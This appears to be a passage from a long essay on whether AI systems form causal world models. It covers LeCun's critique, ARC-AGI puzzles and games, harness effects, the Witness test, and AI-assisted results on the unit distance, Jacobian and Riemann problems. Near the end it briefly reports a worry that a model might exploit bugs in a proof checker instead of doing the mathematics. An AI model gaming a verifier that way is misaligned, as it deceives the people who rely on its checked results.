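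The orbit experiments show a weakness in this argument, because a network can predict very accurately with the wrong kind of model. Diverse data can help by making the wrong model fail during training. Every planet in the orbit data followed the same law of gravity, so the network never had to work out which law applied. *FoLaSim* (2026) describes a small predictor trained on the movements of a robot arm that always looked the same but obeyed different physical laws. The predictor learned to infer the law from the movements and then worked on a real arm without further training. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires this kind of variation in the training data, but far more of it.

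Language models have another advantage over the orbit network, because text records experiments, failures and finished theories as well as observations. Like the Apollo engineers, a model trained on text can learn Newton's law from people who already know it, but it still has to recognise when to use the law.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, believes that networks can learn causal models but that language models are trained the wrong way to do so. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues that people use world models to plan in situations they have never faced. With a language model, he says, "you must train the system for all situations it may encounter", which is close to premise 3.

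LeCun mainly objects to predicting every detail. A language model can give a probability to each possible next word because there are finitely many words. Nobody can assign a probability to every possible next frame of a video, and most of the details do not matter. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume and ignore the position of each molecule. LeCun wants networks to learn this kind of abstraction for themselves.

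His proposed design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), has an encoder that turns each observation into a shorter description and a predictor that works only with these descriptions. In a simple version with actions, training would reduce

‖predictor(encoder(now), action) − encoder(next)‖²

The system does not have to predict details that the encoder leaves out. But an encoder that gave the same description of everything would reduce the prediction error to zero but be useless. LeCun calls this collapse, and designers have to add something to prevent it.

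MuZero gives LeCun's view some support, since it planned well with hidden states that did not have to resemble a board. Dreamer 4 counts somewhat against his view, because it learned the effects of actions in Minecraft by predicting video, although Minecraft looks much simpler than the real world. LeCun also limits his criticism to "pure" language models, and he expects machines to match people in every domain eventually. He accepts that some systems now generate many answers and use a second network to choose among them, which gives them a form of search. His argument is therefore stronger against a network that only predicts the next word than against the systems of late 2026, which also learn by reinforcement and reason at length before they answer.

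*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem as a reason to teach world models directly. It trains a language model to predict how a digital environment will respond to an agent's action. The model can then serve as a simulator for an agent or as part of the agent itself.

Others want to build known physics into the network. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues used a network with Newton's laws of motion built in to recover his law of gravity from orbital data. *LaWM* (2026) takes a more general approach based on the principle of least action, from which physicists can derive the equations of motion for many systems. With plenty of data, it predicted movements in videos only slightly better than most other methods. Its advantage was clearer with a quarter or a tenth of the data, and when it predicted further ahead than in training.

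On kinds of motion left out of training, the methods with built-in physics had average errors of 0.375 to 0.436, compared with 0.439 to 0.488 for the others. The difference is consistent but small, and much less than the contrast between one attempt and a million in the Moon-landing argument.

Someone also has to know which physics to build in. That would have been easy for Apollo's path to the Moon, because engineers already trusted Newton's law. They had no complete theory of the F-1's injector to give a network, so the network would have needed data from the same test stand.

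## Learning unfamiliar rules during a test

A network may learn a good model of orbits or city streets from its training data but still be unable to form a model of something it encounters for the first time. Premise 4 is that current AI systems have this limitation. Chollet's doubts on this point go back to his 2017 forecast about software.

### Why the forecast about software failed

Chollet predicted on The Keras Blog that no amount of data would teach a network to turn product descriptions into software. He expected the same failure for anything that requires reasoning, such as applying the scientific method or planning far ahead, because most computer programs cannot be expressed as a smooth transformation. A program that sorts a list, for example, works in separate steps and has to be exactly right for lists of any length.

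Chollet did not account for networks that write a program to sort a list instead of sorting the list themselves. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he says that language models add numbers correctly only about 70% of the time unless they run code, and that a few lines of Python will sort any list. If a model writes those lines, the computer that runs them carries out the exact steps.

A language model also writes its code one token at a time, reading back everything so far before each new token, so a program of 10,000 tokens takes about 10,000 passes through the network. A coding system can then run the program, read the error messages and correct it. Chollet may still be right about a network that has to produce a whole program in a single pass.

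Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of AI reasoning. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation credits reasoning models with the success of coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and expects AI agents to transform software engineering. It says a field can be automated this way only if the model already knows a lot about the field and its answers can be checked exactly. Programming meets both conditions, because the internet is full of code and a computer can run tests.

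### Adapting after training has ended

Test-time adaptation means reasoning, searching or learning during the task itself. Chollet considers it the key component that classic deep learning lacked. A network that answers in a single pass calculates

answer = f(w, x)

where x is the problem and w stands for the weights, which training has fixed. If x is unlike anything in the training data, the network has no further opportunity to work out what is going on.

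One remedy is to change the weights. In test-time training, the system takes a few more steps of gradient descent on the examples that come with the problem, then answers with the adjusted weights.

A system can also search. It generates many candidate solutions, which may be chains of reasoning in ordinary language or short programs, and checks them against the examples. Suppose that each candidate has a chance p of being right, independently of the others, and that the system can recognise a right one. The chance that at least one of n candidates is right is

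1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each candidate has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one succeeds 63% of the time with a hundred candidates and 99.3% of the time with five hundred. Generating five hundred candidates takes 500 times as much computing as generating one.

A language model can also adapt through its own notes. Its weights stay the same, but whatever it writes becomes part of its input x, so a rule it writes down on its tenth move can change what it does on its fiftieth. Chollet's comparison with a static database doesn't fit this well, because the material the model draws on keeps growing.

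### Puzzles with a few examples

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a rule it has never seen. Each puzzle shows three or four pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. In an easy puzzle, the second grid might be a copy of the first with every enclosed area filled in. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles assume only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and what symmetry looks like. People need about 30 seconds for each puzzle.

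Base language models, which answer without test-time adaptation, did badly. Chollet estimates that developers made these models about 50,000 times larger between 2019 and 2025, while their scores rose from 0% to around 10%. He expected readers of his book to score above 95%.

Adapting during the test helped much more than making models larger. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-made operations. In 2024 every top entry used some form of test-time adaptation, and one that used test-time training scored 53.5%. That December, OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $20,000 per puzzle.

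Chollet wrote that o3 showed "signs of genuine fluid intelligence", meaning the ability to reason about a new problem instead of recalling an answer. This was a large concession, because he had spent years arguing that deep learning models had none. But he objected to how much computation it used. A computer could in principle solve any of these puzzles by trying every possible program until one fitted the examples, so success by an enormous search is weak evidence of intelligence. The o3 result reminded him of "cracking a code with a supercomputer". The model also failed on some puzzles that people found easy.

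The foundation responded in March 2025 with ARC-AGI-2, a set of harder puzzles that are less susceptible to exhaustive search. People took about five minutes per puzzle. At reasonable cost, o3's score fell to the low double digits and base models' scores fell to roughly zero. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the puzzles at $0.20 each.

A year later, the objection about cost was much weaker for these puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 with systems that run without an internet connection, and that the best reached 91.25%. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four graphics processors. Several copies of an open language model wrote and tested programs separately,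 while another component inspected and revised their answers.

The foundation now suspects that developers' models have seen too many similar puzzles, whether or not the developers intended it. This doubt has replaced the one about cost. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning behind the correct ones. Repeating this produces millions of examples, which is the dense coverage that premise 3 requires. As evidence for its suspicion, the foundation cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on one puzzle. The model received only numbers in a grid, with no mention of ARC-AGI or of colours, yet it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI puzzles use for those numbers.

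### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to make that kind of preparation harder. It consists of 135 small games with no instructions or stated goal. The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. Nothing on the screen moves until the player acts.

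The designers left letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. They also tried to measure how different the games were, and considered two games probably too similar if one program that could play both was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately unlike them.

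The foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

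The scoring rewards players who need little experience. For each level, the score is

(h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where a is the number of actions the AI system took, and h is the number taken by a middling player among those who completed the level, such as the third-best of five. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that matches the human pace on the first three and fails the rest scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A very fast win on one level cannot make up for failing another.

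The test counts only actions in the game, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves. This makes the test a reasonable match for premise 2, because the Apollo engineers could also calculate for as long as they liked between flights. A system that tries everything loses nearly all its points, even if it eventually wins.

### From below 1% to 100%

In a preview competition in August 2025, the leading entry scored 12.58% on a few hidden games. It was a small network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, and it explored as widely as it could to raise its chances of reaching a win. Language models did much worse on the full test. When it was released in March 2026, the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

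ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning to explain how two slightly later models failed. In one game, the player must turn a container to the correct side, then dip it in paint. Within six moves, Opus 4.7 had noted that one action turned the container and another applied the paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan. Both models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Breakout. People make similar mistakes. For example, the players in an earlier experiment walked straight up to the princess.

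Winning a level did not prove that a model understood the game either. Opus 4.7 won the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. This mistake didn't stop it from winning the first level, but the next level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, and the model kept clicking. These failures are what we would expect if premise 4 is true.

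They did not last long. The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-harness scores that Faisal reports for the latest models. A harness is the software around an AI model that feeds it observations, carries out its actions and manages its memory.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score with the standard harness | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
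| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 5 was the first model to make a large improvement. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games no model had beaten before.

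Many other current models still do badly on the games. Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, scored 96.5% on the 2019 puzzles and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on the games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% on the games. A high score on the puzzles evidently does not guarantee that a model can learn a game, and premise 4 still fairly describes how these smaller models do on this test.

### Astra's notes on the rules

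ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the best evidence of what the stronger models do differently. Astra turned each game into a compact set of symbols that recorded where the objects were, how they affected one another and which actions to take next. It invented the notation as it went along. In a game with mechanisms that grow and shrink, one of its notes read:

`extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`

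The numbers 8 and 10 stand for the colours of two mechanisms, and the note is a plan for changing the mechanisms' lengths in order. A plan like this depends on predicting what each action will do to the whole arrangement, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do with the paint.

A model's notes alone could be misleading, since it might write down a neat theory and then win by luck. The number of actions it takes is independent evidence. In one set of runs, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games. It found instead that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

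In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for the guards' movements. Another program compared predictions with what happened on the screen. Together, these programs are a causal model in the same sense as the Apollo engineers' equations.

The foundation wrote that ARC-AGI-3 had required AI systems to build "causal world models" efficiently and without instructions, and that "Astra clears this bar". Chollet and others reviewed the text before publication. This statement comes close to a withdrawal of premise 4, at least for small games, although the foundation added that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

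Astra still costs more than people do. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus bonuses. But $342 for a game with several levels is far less than the $20,000 that o3 cost for one puzzle. Chollet also defines intelligence in his book by how much information a system needs to gain new abilities, and computing cost is not part of that definition. A stronger objection under his definition is that Astra was trained on an enormous amount of text before it played its first game, while a person learns the games with far less prior experience of any kind.

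### What the harness contributes

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what Astra retained between moves. With the standard harness, only the model's visible reply carries over to the next move. OpenAI's harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses conversations that no longer fit in the context window.

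In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) cites the foundation's results. Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", but 34 points less in the standard harness at maximum effort. Constantin also criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the models used different harnesses.

That criticism of the comparison is correct, but the title overstates the point. When both models used the standard harness, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores only tripled when the company had already tried the same two memory features on the older model. The features could not have produced Astra's result without a better model.

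The foundation prefers the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. That is a sensible rule for comparing models, but the score with OpenAI's harness is more relevant to premise 4, because the premise is about AI systems and a system includes its memory. OpenAI's harness contains no information about the games, and the people in San Francisco could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

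Some other harnesses give much more help. In one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness whose makers had worked on a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% either way. With a harness like this, developers do part of the discovery instead of the model, and Chollet's idea of developer-aware generalisation excludes that kind of help.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a harness that instructed models to play like physicists by identifying the objects, writing the game's rules as a program, testing the program against everything seen so far and using it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with the harness and 13.33% without it. The public games are easier than the private ones, and the researchers reran games with low scores at a stronger setting and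 kept the better score. Even so, the result suggests that models before Astra could build and test a causal model of a game if someone gave them the method.

Frieder's system for the games used a similar method with an openly available model. Its agents tried short series of actions, then kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the hypotheses they had ruled out. Nobody trained the model on the test games. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours.

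### Practice on similar games

Once the games' format was public, developers could train models on many similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raised this possibility in July, since Anthropic had developed Opus 5 after the format was known and had not explained its jump in performance. Anthropic may have rewarded the model for exploring and finding rules in similar puzzles, though there was no evidence that it had trained the model on the test games.

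The article compared the jump with results from Witness, a test by Guanghan Ning that uses other games with hidden rules. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common elements before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought the pattern was consistent with the model having been trained on that type of puzzle. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a single poor game might be an isolated setback, and that the older model had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made this smaller improvement across Witness as a whole.

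In September, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) published a fuller comparison of 18 models in *Witness*. The test uses 17 private games with 20 levels each. In each game, the player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. After a wrong path, the game marks the cells that broke a rule. Models can keep notes about the rules but cannot run code.

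The best model, Claude Fable 5, completed 24% of the levels. GPT-6 Astra completed 23%, although it had nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's harness. These percentages are low partly because a model must complete each level to reach the next, so failing one hard level early in a game keeps it from attempting the rest. Astra finished 10 of its 85 games and Fable 5 finished two.

Ning and colleagues then gave some models the rules in plain words. On the first five levels of eight public games, Opus 5's score rose from 59.9 to 97.8 out of 100. General advice of the same length raised it only to 63.6. So most of the model's difficulty was in discovering the rules, and once it had them it used them almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra had shown the same gap between discovering rules and using them in the kitchen-robot experiment. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, rose only from 8.0 to 10.1, so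 it also had trouble using rules it was given.

A harness that let models run code raised Opus 5's score on the private games from 30.6 to 68.1. Some of the gain came from simple trial and error, in which a program submitted several paths at once and the game's response showed which was right. When Ning and colleagues excluded levels won this way, the score was still 55.3.

The comparison is good evidence that success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't carry over fully to other games with hidden rules, but weaker evidence about how the models compare with people. The human pace comes only from successful games played by members of Ning's team who had not seen the rules, so nobody knows what share of the levels an ordinary person would complete. The comparison also predates GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2.

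Ning and colleagues tested the effect of practice by training Qwen3.8-27B on 22 public games. On the private games, which had different rules, it completed 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67 before training. It also gained an average of 4.1 percentage points on four outside tests, with tasks such as breaking invented ciphers and discovering physical laws. Practice on hidden-rule games therefore seems to improve discovery in general, though not by much in this case.

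Practice on similar games may have helped the leading models a great deal, but they still had to learn the rules of a private game during the test. People also come with experience of games. The possibility of heavy practice is a better reason to doubt that the models would do as well in a situation unlike a game than to doubt that they learned unfamiliar rules.

### Small worlds and newer tests

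The games are also much simpler than most of the world. The foundation acknowledges that their rules are deterministic and their goals are fixed. If an action moves a block once, it will do so again in the same circumstances, so a single clean trial can rule out a theory. The F-1 engineers could not rely on a single test, because an unstable injector could pass many by chance. A player can also restart a level after a mistake.

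WorldTest, which Archana Warrier and colleagues proposed in October 2025, checks more directly whether a player has formed a model. The player first explores a small grid world with no goal or score. In a related world, the player may then have to predict a hidden part of the screen, notice that a rule has changed or plan a route to a goal. A winning sequence found by luck in one task would help little in the others. Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with three leading AI models from 2025, and the people did better. Those models predate the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so the comparison doesn't show how Astra or Fable 5.2 would do.

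Other new tests change what the player sees. DiG-Bench (2026) hides its rules in a single line of text, so a model needs no spatial reasoning to find them. When Ning and colleagues removed the readable board from Witness and supplied only the raw grid, Opus 5 scored about the same, but Kimi K3's score fell from 24.6 to 8.7. A model can therefore do poorly on such a game because it misread the screen, even if it could have worked out the rules.

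The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with a new idea as well as using known ones.

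## Mathematical problems no one had solved

Open mathematical problems are a demanding test of premise 4 because nobody can train a model on the answer to a problem that no one has solved, whereas a developer can train it on thousands of games that resemble a test. In 2026, AI systems helped settle three problems that had been open for at least 80 years: the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis.

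### Points one unit apart

Suppose someone draws n points on a flat surface. How many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n, because most points have four neighbours one unit away and each pair involves two points. A large grid with a spacing of one fifth of a unit gives nearly 6n, because most points have 12 partners one unit away, four along the grid lines and eight at a slant (since 3² + 4² = 5²).

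Paul Erdős, who posed the problem in 1946, showed that the number of pairs in such grids grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that the number of pairs must grow more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved his conjecture by constructing an infinite family of arrangements that keep pace. Noga Alon, Tim Gowers, Arul Shankar and Jacob Tsimerman verified the proof, according to *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026), and Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is tiny in practice, since n^0.014 is only about 25 for 10¹⁰⁰ points, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed δ above zero.

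*AI Disproves 80-Year-Old Erdős Conjecture* reports that the model used methods from algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers. Part of the reason these methods help can be seen in the grid, where a point's partners correspond to the ways of writing a number as a sum of two squares. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Several experts OpenAI consulted thought a proof that Erdős was right would have been mathematically richer, since it would probably have needed new insights. Tsimerman thought the model had an advantage in persistence because it can work in difficult areas for longer than a mathematician without being overwhelmed.

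The novelty here is a new combination of familiar parts. People only ran the model, checked its proof and improved the exponent, and the paper has no human authors. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt calls the result the first produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

### Three ways to factor a cubic

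The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns when a function's output is enough to recover its input. The functions use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The numbers may be complex, meaning they can involve the square root of −1.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or squashes space near a given input. If it is not zero there, the function can be undone locally, meaning that anyone who knows the output and roughly what the input was can work out the input exactly. According to the conjecture, if such a function can be undone locally everywhere, the output alone is enough to work out the input.

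On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The announcement was a casual post on X, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. The function turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

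The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so it can be undone near any given point. But it sends some different inputs to the same output. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explains why, starting from the school exercise of multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one.

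The cubic t³ + t² − 2t is zero when t is 0, 1 or −2, so it splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways. Each way corresponds to a different input of the function above.

| Linear factor | Quadratic factor | Input (x, y, z) |
|---|---|---|
| t | t² + t − 2 | (−1/2, 2, 36) |
| t − 1 | t² + 2t | (1/3, −4, 0) |
| t + 2 | t² − t | (1/6, −4, −288) |

The function sends all three inputs to (0, −4, 2). These numbers are the cubic's constant term, twice its coefficient of t and twice its coefficient of t³. The product alone doesn't determine which root belonged to the linear factor, so the function cannot be completely undone.

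With a rough idea of the factors, though, the problem is easy. Suppose the linear factor was close to t − 1 and the product now has roots at 0.01, 1.01 and −2.02. The linear factor's root must be 1.01, the one closest to 1. This works as long as the two factors have no root in common.

Tao needs further steps to turn this idea into a counterexample. Doubling the linear factor and halving the quadratic one leaves the product unchanged, so the function would lose information even locally. He prevents this by fixing a number called the resultant at 1. This also prevents the factors from sharing a root, because the resultant is zero exactly when they do. He then requires the product's coefficient of t² to be 1. The two factors have five coefficients in total, so the two conditions leave three dimensions of freedom, matching the product's three remaining coefficients.

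The remaining difficulty is that the permitted factors form a curved set inside a five-dimensional space, while the conjecture is about ordinary, flat space. Tao shows that this particular set can be flattened, and the flattening reversed, using only addition and multiplication. He calls this a miracle and writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. The flattening works for only one of the three essentially different conditions he could have placed on the product.

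Brute force would have been very unlikely to find the formula, because a function of this complexity has only 360 coefficients to adjust, and more than a thousand coefficients in its Jacobian determinant must cancel. Tao's account shows how people can understand the counterexample, but it does not show how Fable found it, because mathematicians worked out the geometry after they had the formula.

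People contributed both the question and the later explanation. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting it. Mathematicians have multiplied polynomials and used resultants for centuries, but nobody had combined these methods to answer this question. The conjecture is still open for functions of two variables.

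*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) gives a small piece of evidence that the model did not simply remember the answer. When its author asked Claude about the conjecture soon after the announcement, Claude replied that no counterexample had been found and asked for a source.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

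Bernhard Riemann extended this function to complex values of s. He proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, it is zero only when the real part of s is 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. If Riemann was right, for example, the standard estimate for the number of primes below a trillion, about 37.6 billion, is off by at most about 1.1 million.

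In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the whole problem. All 650 ideas from its first round failed. In a second round, about 60 copies working together raised the share of zeros proven to be in the right place from 41.6% to 67.2%, but their method could not be extended to all the zeros.

Then, in October, OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which allows zeros in other places but keeps them at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof connected old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would require new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

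Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November, made with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the argument into three parts:

1. A long construction shows that a certain weighted sum over the primes stays below a ceiling throughout very wide ranges.
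2. A zero to the right of the line where the real part is 1/2 would push the sum through that ceiling, so there are none.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first part. Alpöge guided Claude towards an analogue of an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used in a simpler setting, where mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis. Claude proposed a step that Alpöge found astonishing. For a sum over primes up to X, the step would use a chain of about √X theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. For primes up to a million, the chain would have about a thousand lifts.

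People therefore contributed much more here than to the unit distance result. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. But *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as admitting that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

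It is too early to be sure what kind of novelty the proof contains. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao wrote that on a very early look it seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of deep links between number theory and other fields. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who notes that he is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Tao had said in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a connection between areas that no one had connected before. In October he still thought the problem was out of AI's reach and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

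Mathematicians have only begun to understand the argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page working guide written with the help of AI models, reduces the key inequality to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis but leaves out the hard arithmetic estimate. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true."

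The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing a proof and takes it off the library shelf. In a footnote to *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), he accepted a reader's criticism that the comparison made Alpöge sound too passive, and added that he did not know how to judge the achievement. The 17 million lines may still contain a new concept, but so far experts have described all three results mainly as new uses of known mathematics.

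### Why mathematics suits trial and error

Suppose one idea in 10,000 leads to a proof, and a solver can only try ideas one after another. It will need about 10,000 attempts on average. The search will take about a week if each check takes a minute, but more than 800 years if an expert needs a month for each check.

Computers have made some checks in mathematics very quick. Anyone can test the Jacobian counterexample with a few lines of code. Even for the Riemann proof, Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent program checked the whole exported proof in less than 28 minutes. By contrast, the mathematician Brian Conrad had spent months reading Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. When a colleague posted the draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement, readers using AI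 models reported problems in it within about eight hours. Persiflage was wary of those reports, since chatbots often raise serious objections to errors that are easy to fix.

Mistakes in mathematics also use few resources. Claude's 650 failed ideas used some computing time, whereas the F-1 engineers needed four years of test firings, and an unstable engine could destroy itself.

Several systems exploit this. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve repeatedly varies computer programs and keeps those that score better. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23 and matched it on 36. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months. Another system, built by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, uses language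 models to propose steps and Lean to check each one. It solved nine of Erdős's open problems, according to *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026).

A check used this often must be very reliable. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000, it will accept about ten bad proofs among 10,000 attempts, even if only one attempt is correct. Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. He wrote a new checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

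That checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof. Checking a proof doesn't establish that its theorem states the hypothesis correctly, so volunteers also compared Alpöge's theorem with a version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof within about a day.

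Even when a proof is easy to check, a solver still has to work out what to try. If there are 100 possible moves at each step, a 50-step proof is one of 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, too many for any computer to search. Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person could. Claude did search widely, but some sense of which ideas were promising must have narrowed the search enormously. Part of that sense came from Alpöge, though in the unit distance result nearly all of it must have come from the model.

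This is difficult to reconcile with the claim that AI systems can only repeat what their training densely covered. It is less direct evidence about causal models, because numbers do not cause one another and nobody can intervene on them. A mathematical problem is also fully defined, whereas the Apollo engineers had no complete list of the conditions their rocket would meet, so nobody noticed that frozen air was protecting a fuel pipe during ground tests.

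### What the models had read

Sceptics can object that these models had learned from practically all published mathematics. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who thinks the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Claude combined this earlier work and could not have produced the argument without it.

But the Apollo engineers inherited their physics too. John Houbolt used Tsiolkovsky's existing rocket equation to argue for a separate lunar lander. If relying on inherited theory disqualifies Claude, it also disqualifies Houbolt. Premise 1 requires only that the task as a whole had no examples, which was true of both proving the Riemann hypothesis and landing a crew on the Moon.

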